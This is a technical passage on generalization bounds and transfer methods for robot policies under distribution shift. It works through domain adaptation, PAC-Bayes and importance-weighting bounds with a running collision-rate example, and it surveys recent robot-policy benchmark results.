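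Li and colleagues study the effect of choosing the wrong radius. If it is too small, the test distribution may lie outside the ball, and if it is too large, the learner gives up performance to protect against shifts that don't occur. They find that a ball works best when one knows the size of the shift but not its direction. When one knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better. It sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, then makes the loss grow as slowly as possible with distance from the training distribution.

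The engineer can likewise start from an acceptable collision rate and calculate how large a shift her bound allows. If the customer will accept collisions in 20% of rooms, her guarantee covers every shift up to kl(0.20, 0.13) = 0.019. That allows the share of rooms with narrow doorways to rise from 10% to about 16%, if nothing else changes. She still can't prove that the building is within this range, but the customer may know how many narrow doorways it has.

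## Domain adaptation bounds that use data from the new environments

A bound from a KL or Wasserstein ball is only as reliable as the engineer's guess at the size of the shift. If she can visit the customer's building, she can replace part of that guess with data. The kind of data she collects there determines how much of the guess she can replace.

In supervised learning, a labelled example comes with its correct answer and an unlabelled one does not. Control problems have no correct answers, but a similar distinction applies. An environment is labelled for a policy if someone can run the policy there and score the run. It is unlabelled if there is only a scan, a floor plan or a sensor log. The engineer's thousand training rooms are labelled for every controller, because she can simulate any of them in any room. A room in the building is labelled only for the controllers that she actually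 runs there. (If a scan is complete enough to load into the simulator, she can score runs in it too, but those labels are only as good as the simulator's physics.)

Most of the theory assumes labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and it concerns classifiers. Its bounds use the rate at which two classifiers disagree, which reveals nothing about two controllers that pass a pillar on different sides. But the engineer can fix a controller and train a classifier to predict, from the scan of a room, whether that controller will collide there. The result of the run is the label. Then

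collision rate in the building ≤ share of the building's rooms where the predictor expects a collision + the predictor's error rate in the building.

She can count the first term from scans, and a domain adaptation bound limits the second. If the predictor always predicts no collision, its error rate equals the controller's collision rate, so a bound on its error also bounds the collision rate.

### Training error, divergence and λ

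The best-known bound is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Every predictor in a chosen class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + ½d + λ,

where d measures how different the two distributions look to predictors in that class, and λ is the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single predictor in the class achieves.

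Suppose the robot now has to get through corridors. Of the engineer's 1,000 training corridors, 900 are wide and 100 are narrow. The best of her fifty controllers collides in 45 of the wide ones and 35 of the narrow ones, so its training cost is again 0.08. In the building, half the corridors are narrow. If the true collision rates are 5% in wide corridors and 35% in narrow ones, and stay the same in the building, the cost there is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.20.

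½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors, between how often the two disagree in the training corridors and how often they disagree in the building. Suppose the predictors use only the width of a corridor. One never predicts a collision, and another predicts a collision in every narrow corridor. They disagree in 10% of the training corridors and 50% of the building's corridors. No other pair has a larger difference, so ½d is 0.40.

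The best single predictor always predicts no collision. It is wrong in 8% of the training corridors and 20% of those in the building, so λ is 0.28. The bound on the collision rate is then 0.08 + 0.40 + 0.28 = 0.76, almost four times the true rate.

The proof takes three steps. Let h be the engineer's predictor and h* the one that achieves λ.

1. In the building, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
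2. The rate at which they disagree differs between the building and training by at most ½d.
3. In training, they disagree at most as often as h is wrong plus as often as h* is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound. Only the disagreement between h and h* has to carry over between the distributions, so the divergence can ignore any difference that doesn't change how often two predictors in the class disagree. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound with a stricter divergence that covers every possible event, but nobody can estimate that divergence accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions.

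The engineer can estimate d from scans alone, using a classifier that tells old rooms from new ones. If its accuracy on equal numbers of each is a, her estimate of ½d is 2a − 1. A classifier that attributes every narrow corridor to the building correctly classifies 90% of the training corridors and 50% of the building's. Its accuracy is 70%, which again gives 0.40. The formula requires the best classifier of a certain kind, but nobody knows how to find it for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2022) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that an approximation gives a lower limit on the divergence, while a guarantee needs an upper limit.

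Sampling error adds a further term. With m scans from each source, it is

4 · √( [ 2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ) ] / m ),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of predictors is. For linear predictors that use ten measurements of each corridor, v is 11. With a thousand scans from each source and 99% confidence, the term is 1.66, so the bound is vacuous whatever the other terms are. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about half a million scans from each.

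### Why λ needs labels

λ includes the error of h* in the building, and nobody can measure an error without labels. The building with polished floors shows what can go wrong. Scans of its rooms look just like the simulator's, so d is zero. But the robot collides in a further 10% of them, and no predictor can be right about both versions of such a room, so λ is at least 0.10. In a building with the same rooms and ordinary floors, λ could be zero. The engineer would have identical scans in both cases.

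Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as a measure of whether adaptation is possible. If no predictor does well in both places, training data are a poor guide to the building. They expect λ to be small in many applications, such as a spam filter trained on some people's email and used on another person's, because people mostly agree on what spam is. The corresponding argument for a robot is that physics is the same everywhere, so a sufficiently complete description of a room determines the result of a run. This is a reason to include friction and lighting in the description. However, a predictor that can use a richer description usually belongs to a larger class, which makes d larger and harder to estimate.

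The corridor example shows another weakness. Width alone doesn't determine whether the robot collides, so even the best predictor is often wrong, and λ includes those errors in both places. The collision rate of 0.20 that the engineer wants to bound is also part of λ.

If she had runs from the building, she could put an upper limit on λ by testing any one predictor in both places. But she could also use those runs to measure the controller's collision rate, which is what she wanted to know. Breitholtz and Johansson make the same objection for classifiers.

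When a few labelled examples from the test distribution are available, Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted average, α × test error + (1 − α) × training error. The bias of this average is at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so a larger α reduces the bias but makes the average noisier if there are few test examples. With the best α, their bound is at least as tight as one that uses only the test data.

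When the engineer is judging a controller she has already chosen, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.21 at 99% confidence from 50 scored runs in the building. Adding the training data improves the bound only if ½d + λ is below 0.21. In the corridors, ½d + λ is 0.68, so she should use the 50 runs and ignore the thousand training runs.

### Two PAC-Bayes versions

The divergence d depends on the worst pair of predictors in the class, even if neither would ever be used. PAC-Bayes bounds can average over the posterior instead. *PAC-Bayesian Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Laviolette and colleagues, 2012) gives an early bound of this kind. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) improves it and compares it with a second one.

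Both bounds start from the same identity. Draw two predictors independently from the posterior. If they disagree about a corridor, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Their average error is therefore

error = ½ × disagreement + joint error,

where the joint error is the probability that both are wrong. The engineer can measure disagreement in the building from scans, but she needs labels for the joint error.

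The *disagreement bound* applies the identity in both places and compares the results:

test error ≤ training error + ½ |disagreement in the building − disagreement in training| + λρ.

The last term, λρ, is the absolute difference between the joint errors in the two places.

The *ratio bound* uses the building's disagreement as it is and deals only with the joint error:

test error ≤ ½ × disagreement in the building + β × joint error in training + η.

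Here β is the largest factor by which any kind of environment is more common in the building than in training. The term η covers the building's environments that could never occur in training, and is at most their share of the total. (Germain and colleagues give a family of such bounds, in which β can also be an average of the ratios instead of their maximum.)

Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to the predictor that never predicts a collision and the one that predicts a collision in every narrow corridor.

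| | Training corridors | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Joint error | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Average error | 0.095 | 0.275 |

The disagreement bound is 0.095 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.275, which happens to equal the true error. But the 0.08 is λρ, which she cannot estimate without labels from the building. Germain and colleagues assume that λρ is small and leave it out when they train a classifier. Omitting λρ here would give 0.195, which is below the true error.

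The ratio bound is 0.125 + 5 × 0.07 = 0.475, because narrow corridors are five times as common in the building. It is looser, but none of its terms depend on labels from the building, as long as the collision rate for each width stays the same. If we replace λρ with a limit based on the same ratio, the disagreement bound also becomes 0.475, and in less favourable cases this version is worse than the ratio bound.

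Germain, Habrard and colleagues introduced the ratio bound in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2016), where they call the uncheckable term in their earlier bound a major weakness. That term depends on the posterior, so training can increase it undetected, whereas β and η are the same for every posterior. Results from the 2012 paper suggest how suddenly adaptation can fail. The task was to separate two interlocking half-moons of points after a rotation. With rotations of 20 to 40 degrees, the adapted classifier was more than 97% accurate. At 50 degrees its accuracy fell to 53%, below the 60% that the same method reached without adaptation.

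For a single controller, the posterior can put all its weight on the predictor that always predicts no collision. The disagreement is then zero, and the disagreement bound becomes trivial because it limits the building's collision rate only to the training rate plus the difference between the two rates. The ratio bound is still informative, limiting the collision rate to 5 × 0.08 = 0.40, or to 0.65 if she starts from the 13% that Maurer's bound guarantees.

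The ratio bound also works when the new environment contains something absent from the training data. In the building where one room in ten has glass walls and the rest resemble the training rooms, the KL divergence is infinite, but the ratio bound still gives a finite limit. Matt-walled rooms are 0.9 times as common as in training, and η is at most 0.1, so the limit is 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 = 0.22. If she has only 200 scans and 20 of them show glass, the true share of glass rooms could be up to about 18%, and the limit rises to 0.28 at 98% confidence. She still has to assume that the other rooms resemble the training rooms.

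Computing either bound for a learned posterior also requires a margin for sampling error. The posterior's KL divergence from the prior is doubled in the margins for disagreement and joint error, because both quantities involve two independent draws from the posterior.

### Importance weighting

The ratio bound multiplies every training failure by five, including the 45 collisions in wide corridors, which are less common in the building than in training. Importance weighting gives each training environment its own factor, the ratio of its frequency in the building to its frequency in training. Wide corridors get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and narrow ones get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted training cost is

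(45 × 0.56 + 35 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.20,

which is the collision rate in the building.

This is possible if the shift is a covariate shift and every kind of corridor in the building also occurs in training (overlap). Breitholtz and Johansson note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift without labels from the test distribution. If the building's floors are polished, the weighted cost is still 0.20, so the engineer gets no warning.

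Weighting also makes the data less informative, because a few environments now have a large influence on the estimate. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the corridors this is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. Even 360 is too high for this controller, because the formula ignores that the controller collides mainly in the corridors with large weights. The controller's weighted cost varies about as much as an average over 190 corridors from the building would.

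For a guarantee, Breitholtz and Johansson divide the weighted costs by the largest weight β, so that they lie between 0 and 1, then apply a PAC-Bayes bound and multiply the result by β:

test cost ≤ (weighted training cost)/γ + β · [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln(1/δ) ] / ( 2γ(1 − γ)N ).

The engineer chooses γ between 0 and 1 in advance. With γ = 0.75, the limit on the collision rate is 0.267 + 0.114, or about 38%.

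With only two kinds of corridor, she can get a slightly tighter limit by applying Maurer's bound to each width separately, allowing each half of the total probability of error. The limits are 9.7% for wide corridors and 59.5% for narrow ones, and their average is 35%.

The table compares the methods. The middle column assumes that she knows the training collision rates exactly, and the last column allows for sampling error at 99% confidence. All rows except the last assume that she knows the building's share of narrow corridors, and the second also assumes that someone has told her λ.

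| Method | Limit with exact training rates | Limit from the data |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.51 and nothing else | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Ben-David and colleagues' bound | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Ratio bound | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Importance weighting | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Separate limits for each width | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 100 scored runs in the building, with 20 collisions | – | 0.34 |

The last row uses training data only to choose the controller. A hundred runs in the building are slightly more useful than a thousand weighted training runs, and using them doesn't require assuming covariate shift or overlap. Importance weighting is therefore most useful when runs in the building are dangerous or expensive and scans are cheap.

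She usually has to estimate the weights. If 100 of 200 scans show narrow corridors, the true share of narrow corridors could be as high as 61%. The limit in the fifth row then rises from 35% to 40%, and the confidence falls to 98%.

The effective sample size shrinks quickly when corridors differ in more than width. If lighting and clutter each shift as much as width does, and all three shift independently, the weights multiply and the effective sample size of the thousand corridors falls to 47. With ten such features, it falls below one. The engineer should therefore weight only by features that affect collisions. But if she leaves out one that does, the collision rate for a given description differs between the two places, and the weighted cost is wrong.

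Rare environments are a problem even with a single feature. If only 1% of the training corridors had been narrow, each narrow one would have had a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would have been 40. When the new environments are a subset of the training ones, the effective sample size is the number of training environments in that subset. If the building contains only the kinds of room that make up 5% of the training set, each training room of those kinds gets a weight of 20, the others get zero, and the effective sample size is 50.

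### When unlabelled data are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions a learner needs when it has labelled training data and unlabelled test data. Among the assumptions it considers are that the training and test input distributions are close (small d) and that some predictor in the class does well on both distributions (small λ).

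Neither condition is enough alone. With the polished floors, the distributions of rooms were identical, but the collision rate was 10 points higher. For the opposite case, suppose every room in the building has glass walls, every training room has matt ones, and two predictors are perfect on the training rooms. One predicts a collision in every glass room and the other predicts none. If all the building's rooms have the same result, one of the predictors is perfect in both places, so λ is zero. But neither the training data nor any number of scans can show which one it is. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help, because that only requires each kind of room to have the same collision rate in both places, and no kind of room occurs in both.

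Even when adaptation is possible in principle, it can take a lot of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the total sample size has to grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. For example, if there are a million equally common kinds of room and the engineer has a thousand rooms from each source, only about one kind will appear in both samples, so she can't estimate weights by comparing frequencies directly. The paper also shows that, in some settings, most of the sample can be unlabelled test data, and the labelled part needs to be no larger than in ordinary learning.

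The bound of Ben-David and colleagues suggests processing the inputs so that training and test data look alike, then learning a predictor with low training error. This makes the first two terms of the bound small, but it can make λ large. A known counterexample shows this and can be restated for a robot that navigates by camera.

Suppose brightness is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the training rooms and between 2 and 3 in the building. The robot collides when brightness is below 0.5, because the image is too dark, or above 2.5, because of glare. A predictor that uses both limits is always right, so λ is zero. A predictor that has learned only the lower limit from the training rooms predicts no collisions in the building and is wrong in half its rooms.

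The engineer adds an automatic correction that subtracts 2 from the brightness in the building. Corrected brightness is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both places, so the divergence is zero. But a low value means a collision in training and a safe crossing in the building, and a high value means the reverse. Any prediction based on corrected brightness is therefore right in one place and wrong in the other, so a predictor's two error rates always add up to 1. The predictor that is perfect in training is wrong in every room of the building, whereas before the correction it was wrong in half of them.

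The bound is still correct because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but she would see only that the training error and the divergence are both zero. Breitholtz and Johansson avoid learned representations for a related reason: covariate shift can hold for the original inputs but not for their learned representations. Methods that match representations during training can still work well, but their low divergence is not evidence that they have done so.

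### How tight the bounds are in practice

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 papers with adaptation bounds. They report that none of the papers calculated its whole bound for any problem, and that 22 of the bounds contain a term that needs test labels or an extra assumption. Most of the papers used their bounds to motivate training methods instead.

Breitholtz and Johansson then tested four bounds with neural networks on two image tasks. The bounds were the disagreement bound, the ratio bound, importance weighting, and a bound based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two samples by comparing the similarity of inputs within and between them. In one task, the networks classified digits as 0–4 or 5–9. The training and test data both mixed plain black-and-white digits with digits on photographic backgrounds, but in different proportions. In the other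 task, the networks classified chest X-rays by whether they had any findings. The training data combined one collection of X-rays with a fifth of another, and the test data were the rest of the second. Breitholtz and Johansson designed both tasks to satisfy covariate shift and overlap, with a largest weight of about 11.

Despite these favourable conditions, all four bounds were vacuous at first. The main cause was the KL divergence between the trained network and a prior that contained no information about the task. Importance weighting and the ratio bound make this worse, because they multiply the divergence by the largest weight. For example, with 50,000 training images, a KL divergence of 5,000 and γ = 0.5, the KL term in the importance-weighting bound is 0.2 if there is no shift and 2.2 if the largest weight is 11.

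They then used data-dependent priors. They trained a network for one pass on part of the training data and centred the prior on its weights. They continued training on all the data to get the posterior, but computed the bound only on data not used for the prior. Learning a prior from demonstrations and computing the guarantee from fresh environments follows the same idea.

With these priors, some of the bounds became informative. The disagreement bound was the tightest, but Breitholtz and Johansson needed test labels to compute λρ. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight, and was the tightest of those that need no test labels. The ratio bound was usually looser than either, and the MMD bound included a large penalty for the distance between the two sets of images, which training could not reduce.

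These results are encouraging for importance weighting, but they are not yet guarantees. Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that they knew the weights exactly, which they could do because they had mixed the datasets themselves. They warn that even small errors in the weights could change the bound greatly. They also estimated the posterior's average error from only five pairs of sampled networks and added no margin for sampling error. With ten networks and the margin used for Majumdar and colleagues' robots, an observed error of 10% would become a limit of 59%. More samples would reduce the margin but require more computation.

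The networks with the lowest bounds also did not have the lowest test error. Test error often kept falling as training continued and the KL divergence grew, so stopping when the bound was lowest would have been too early. The bounds seemed more useful for choosing between types of network, though Breitholtz and Johansson consider that evidence inconclusive.

They recommend importance weighting with a data-dependent prior if overlap holds. Otherwise they consider the MMD bound the most promising, because it doesn't strictly need overlap. It assumes instead that the expected loss varies smoothly with the input, which would be hard for the engineer to defend because collision costs are not smooth.

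## Training a policy so that it transfers

A bound limits how badly a policy can do in the customer's building, but it doesn't change the policy. To reduce collisions there, the engineer has to train the policy differently. Some training methods need no data from the building, while others need a log of the robot's motion there, a few demonstrations, or hours of practice.

### Generated environments

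Real environments are often scarce, while a program can produce any number of rough imitations. If the engineer simply adds these to her training set, the set no longer comes from the distribution she wants a guarantee for. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models*, avoid this by using generated environments only for the prior:

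1. Choose a generator. For a robot arm that has to grasp mugs, they used random hollow cylinders.
2. Draw 50 datasets of 50 generated environments each.
3. Train one policy on each dataset, with a fixed algorithm and random seed, so that the dataset alone determines the policy.
4. Give the 50 policies equal prior probability.
5. Run all of them in the real environments and choose the posterior that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound.

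This turns a neural network problem back into a choice among fifty controllers. The KL divergence can't exceed ln 50, however many weights each network has. A poor generator makes the PAC-Bayes bound looser, but the bound still holds.

They tested this on a simulated drone flying through a tunnel with 23 obstacles. The table compares it with an earlier method that learns its prior from some of the real environments. Costs are percentages, and the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

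| Real environments | Bound, generated prior | Estimated true cost | Bound, earlier method | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9 | 13.8 | 29.8 | 19.7 |
| 1,480 | 19.6 | 13.8 | 26.0 | 18.3 |
| 4,480 | 16.8 | 13.9 | 21.5 | 18.4 |

The generator behind these figures placed 30 obstacles in each tunnel, so practice in harder environments seems to have helped. With 980 real environments, even a generator with only 10 obstacles gave a better bound than the earlier method. (The 30 was the best of six settings. If the choice came after seeing the bounds, it adds ln 6 to the complexity term, which raises the first limit by less than a percentage point.)

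The drone's cost is the share of 12 planned manoeuvres that it fails to complete, and the bound limits the average of this cost. A collision during the last manoeuvre gives a cost of only 1/12, so an average cost of 0.168 is compatible with a collision in every tunnel. Agarwal and colleagues summarise their results as guaranteed success in 80–95% of new environments, which is not quite what the bound guarantees for the drone.

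The mug result is a true success rate. With the same 500 simulated mugs that Ren and colleagues used, the guarantee rose from 93% to 94.6%. Those mugs have only a small number of basic shapes, which limits this result too. A real robot arm lifted mugs in 29 of 30 attempts, but with only ten different mugs.

The method improves both the policy and the guarantee, as long as the robot's new environments come from the same distribution as the real training environments. If the engineer generates some rooms with glass walls, her controllers may learn to avoid glass, but the guarantee would still apply only to rooms like the real ones she trained on, which have matt walls.

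### Features that hide the order of the data

Deceptive risk minimisation, the training method that Majumdar built on a shift detector, also needs nothing from the building. It does need training data in which conditions have already changed a little. Whatever changed during data collection may change more in use, so the policy should learn not to rely on it. Training works as follows:

1. Keep the data in the order of collection.
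2. Let one part of the network turn each image into a list of features, and another part predict the correct action from that list.
3. Run a conformal martingale on the features. Its capital grows if they change over time.
4. Adjust the whole network to minimise the prediction error plus λ times the average capital, where λ is a constant. Smooth approximations replace the ranks in the martingale.

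For concept shift, the detector compares only examples that have the same label.

In one experiment, a classifier predicts a label from two inputs. The first determines the label, except that a random 25% of labels are flipped. The second agrees with the label 100% of the time at the start of training, 70% at the end, and only 10% in testing. Using only the second input gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in testing, while using only the first gives 75% in both. With ordinary training, the classifier relied heavily on the second input, and its accuracy fell sharply in testing. Majumdar reports that deceptive risk minimisation nearly reached 75%.

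The results in his appendix are less reassuring. What appear to be the same settings average 63% in testing over five runs, and other settings range from 51% to 72%. The value of λ with the highest training accuracy (74%) reached only 57% in testing, while the value with the lowest (67%) reached 72%, so an engineer without test data would probably choose the wrong one.

In a second experiment, a network classified handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first half of training, 60% in the second half and 10% in testing. Deceptive risk minimisation did about as well as invariant risk minimisation, an older method that requires the time of the change as an input.

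The third experiment used the 300 robot-arm demonstrations in which the colours of the table and bowl changed twice. The robot had to put a red block in the bowl. The test used much stronger greens than the demonstrations. Ordinary behaviour cloning was nearly perfect on the training colours and much worse on the new ones. The policy trained to hide the colour changes performed well on both.

The training colours differed only in their blue and green components, so a network could learn to ignore those and still fail when the red component changes. Majumdar gives this as one way the method can fail. Another is that this detector may fail on the features where a better one would succeed. As with matched features in domain adaptation, features that look stable may still have a different relation to the correct action after the shift.

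The method would not help with the engineer's simulated rooms, because she drew them at random and their order contains no information. It suits data that people collected over weeks or months.

This training improves the policy but provides no guarantee. Majumdar does prove that the test loss is close to the training loss if training and test data together would fool a sufficiently fast detector. But the engineer cannot check this condition before deployment because it depends on the test data.

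### Rewards that correct for different physics

Suppose the robot has driven a little on the building's polished floors. The engineer has a log of states, actions and next states, but no scores. Eysenbach, Asawa and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, use such a log to change the reward in the simulator. To the reward for each step they add

Δr = ln[ p_building(next state | state, action) / p_simulator(next state | state, action) ].

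For example, suppose hard braking stops the robot in time with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.3 on the polished floor. When the simulated robot stops in time, the correction is ln(0.3/0.9) = −1.10. When it slides, the correction is ln(0.7/0.1) = +1.95. The average in the simulator is 0.9 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × 1.95 = −0.79, which discourages hard braking. If gentle braking has the same effect on both floors, its correction is zero, and the policy learns to brake early and gently. The average correction is minus the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions, so it is never positive.

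The engineer doesn't know these probabilities, but two classifiers can estimate their ratio. Both predict whether a step came from the building or the simulator. The first takes the state, action and next state as input, and the second takes only the state and action. Δr is the first classifier's log-odds for the building minus the second's. The subtraction removes differences between the building and the simulator in how often the robot was in that state.

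Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In three, the target robot had a disabled joint, and in the fourth, the target environment had an obstacle that the source lacked. They collected one step in the target for every ten in the source. On three of the four tasks, the policy needed a fifth to a tenth as much target experience to match or exceed the final performance of a policy trained directly in the target. But on two of the tasks, fine-tuning a source policy in the target did about as well.

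The correction penalises every difference between the simulator and the building, including favourable ones. If the building's floors had better grip than the simulator's, the policy would avoid using the extra grip. The correction also requires a simulator that can produce every outcome possible in the building.

According to the theory, the learned policy is nearly as good as the best policy for the target if that best policy does about equally well in the source. This result assumes exact corrections and does not limit how often either policy fails, so the engineer would still need a separate bound on the collision rate.

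### Training on simulation and reality together

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers pretrain them on data from many robots and then fine-tune them on a few demonstrations of the task at hand. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, combine the real demonstrations with simulation in two stages:

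1. Fine-tune the model on a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones.
2. Continue with reinforcement learning in the simulator, but keep adding the imitation error on the real demonstrations to the loss, so that the model doesn't forget them.

The table shows the average success rates of two models tested on a real arm that had to pick up an object, push a cube, and open and close a drawer.

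| Model | Real demonstrations only | Stage 1 | Stages 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

These gains are large but come from one training run per condition and only 20 trials for each drawer task. They are also uneven. After both stages, π0.5 closed the drawer every time but pushed the correct cube in only 18% of trials.

The real demonstrations were essential on the picking task, where π0.5 succeeded in 81% of trials after both stages but in only 6% when Shi and colleagues removed the real data from both. Making the simulator more varied did not replace them, and training with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds reached only 11%. Adding 1,000 visually altered copies of the real demonstrations did not help either, giving 67% compared with 72% for the unaltered ones alone. On this task, the robot seems to have needed practice at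 new movements more than new images.

The trials run after the two stages can produce a guarantee, though neither stage does. The 81% success rate comes from 52 successes in 64 trials. If those trials were independent draws, inverting the bound for a fixed policy guarantees, with 99% confidence, a success rate of at least 64% on that task at that table.

### One demonstration and six hours of practice

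Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, fine-tune π0.5 on a single demonstration of a new task. They then freeze it and train a second, small network to edit the actions it proposes. The small network learns by trial and error in the new environment, and its only feedback is whether the robot completed the task. At first the robot may succeed in 2% to 5% of attempts, so the training algorithm replays the successes more often than the failures.

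Without a demonstration, π0.5 never succeeded on ten long simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. One demonstration raised the average success rate to 33.5%, and practice raised it to 91.2%. On three simulated kitchen tasks, practice raised the average from 22% to 89%. Including a fourth kitchen task, on which no method ever succeeded, lowers the 89% to 67%. On two tasks with a real two-armed robot, about six hours of practice raised the average from 33.5% to 73.5%, with 15 test runs per task.

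The adapted policies kept most of their performance when tested with colours, textures or instruction wording that had not appeared in practice. Kowshik and colleagues attribute this to the frozen pretrained network, because the policies had the same robustness before any practice.

Success fell sharply when a change required different movements. When two objects swapped starting positions, average success on five tasks fell from 89% to zero. When the target object had a different shape, average success on four tasks fell from 92.5% to 29%. Most of that 29% came from one task, where success was still 91%. On two of the others, it was below 3%.

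Practice can cover larger changes in position if the starting positions vary more as training goes on. With this curriculum, the policy recovered most of the advantage of a policy trained on 50 demonstrations, but it still could not work out a new way to grasp an object.

Because the policy changes while it practises, the engineer has to specify what a guarantee covers. She can freeze the policy after practice and test it in fresh runs, which gives a guarantee for that site. If she wants to promise customers that the procedure will work at new sites, each data point is a site where the robot has practised and then been tested. Limiting the margin to 0.1 at 99% confidence takes 231 sites, as with the factories. At six hours of practice per site, that is almost 1,400 hours.

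### Where large robot policies stand

LIBERO is no longer very informative about the best policies, which succeed in 97% to 99% of its simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO-Plus varies those tasks by changing the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. It has 10,030 variants, with one trial each. The highest recent score is 88.6%, which Zuo, An and colleagues (2026) call state of the art in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*. They obtained it by having a policy called ImageWAM generate its next actions and images from recent ones instead of from random noise. *ΔWAM* (2026) and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) report somewhat lower scores for other policies.

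| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Camera changes | Changes in starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 99.0% | 82.5% | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| π0.5, changed by Zuo and colleagues | 99.0% | 84.5% | 73.4% | 79.4% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 60.9% | – |
| ImageWAM, changed by Zuo and colleagues | 97.8% | 88.6% | 82.2% | 73.9% |

Progress has been rapid since OpenVLA, a 2024 model, and not all of it comes from training on altered tasks. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy called ABot-M0 reached 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus after training only on LIBERO.

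Small differences between papers mean little, because unmodified π0.5 scores 80.7% in Zuo and colleagues' table and 85.7% in *ΔWAM*. The total score also depends on how many variants of each kind the benchmark contains. For a customer whose cameras get knocked out of position, the camera score is more relevant, and ΔWAM scores 60.9% there, compared with 87.8% in total.

The severity of a change matters as much as its kind. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), success on LIBERO-Plus falls from 90.5% at the easiest of five levels to 56.3% at the hardest. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests the model GR00T N1.7 at three levels of severity. Its success rate drops from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moves further from its usual position, but changes in brightness make almost no difference.

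*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a harder benchmark, with 22 kinds of change that are present from the start of a run and 20 that happen during it, such as an object moving while the robot reaches for it. None of the 17 policies tested had an average success rate above 71% with the initial changes or 82% with the changes during a run, although the best succeed in over 97% of the unchanged tasks.

Training on the changes in LIBERO-Plus seems to have brought almost no benefit under those in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. OpenVLA-OFT+, a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO-Plus data, scores 79.6% on LIBERO-Plus according to *AgenticRoboRL* (2026). Under the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* changes that are present from the start, it averages 59.2%, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT.

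Training a policy on the kinds of change it will face can improve its success rate substantially. Fine-tuning π0.5 on 80 demonstrations with five kinds of change raised its success rate on new tasks with the same kinds of change from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two thirds of that gain came from tasks with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 20% to 96%. With a displaced camera, success reached only 21%.

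Combinations of changes produced the worst results. Five policies that each succeeded at least 70% of the time when certain changes occurred separately succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time when those changes occurred together. These scores may make the policies look more fragile than they are. There are eight test tasks, and nearly every score is close to one in eight, so the combinations may have made seven of the tasks almost impossible for any policy.

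### Why the best transfer comes without a guarantee

The method that uses generated environments is the only one above with a PAC-Bayes guarantee, and its policies are small networks applied within a single distribution of environments. The large models handle far more variety, but the evidence for them is measured success rates rather than a proven bound.

Fine-tuning a network with billions of weights would normally make the KL divergence far too large for a useful PAC-Bayes bound. The pretrained network could serve as the prior, but only if its training data did not include the environments used for the bound. Such an overlap is hard to rule out when the data come from many robots and the internet. Kowshik and colleagues suspect that it explains the 40% success rate π0.5 reached on one real task after a single demonstration.

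The other reason is that nobody has specified a distribution for the new environments. LIBERO-Plus is a list of changes its designers thought worth testing, so a score of 88.6% measures performance only on those changes. To turn it into a guarantee for a building, the engineer would have to know how often each change occurs there and that the list omits nothing important. Most of these methods are meant for cases where she doesn't know this.

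She can still get a guarantee for a large model if she can sample environments from the building. The fifty policies in Agarwal and colleagues' method could be fifty vision-language-action models, trained in any way, and choosing among them would still add at most ln 50 to the bound's complexity term. A single finished model adds nothing to that term, so she needs only fresh runs. Robotics papers rarely include enough runs for a strong guarantee. The best real-robot result after one demonstration was 12 successes in 15 runs, which guarantees a success rate of only about 42% at 99% confidence. Even 15 successes in 15 runs would guarantee only 74%.

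## Checking a guarantee before relying on it

Fresh runs in the robot's future surroundings can certify any policy, so a bound computed from training environments is useful only if it does better than such a test, or if no such test is possible.

### Testing the finished policy

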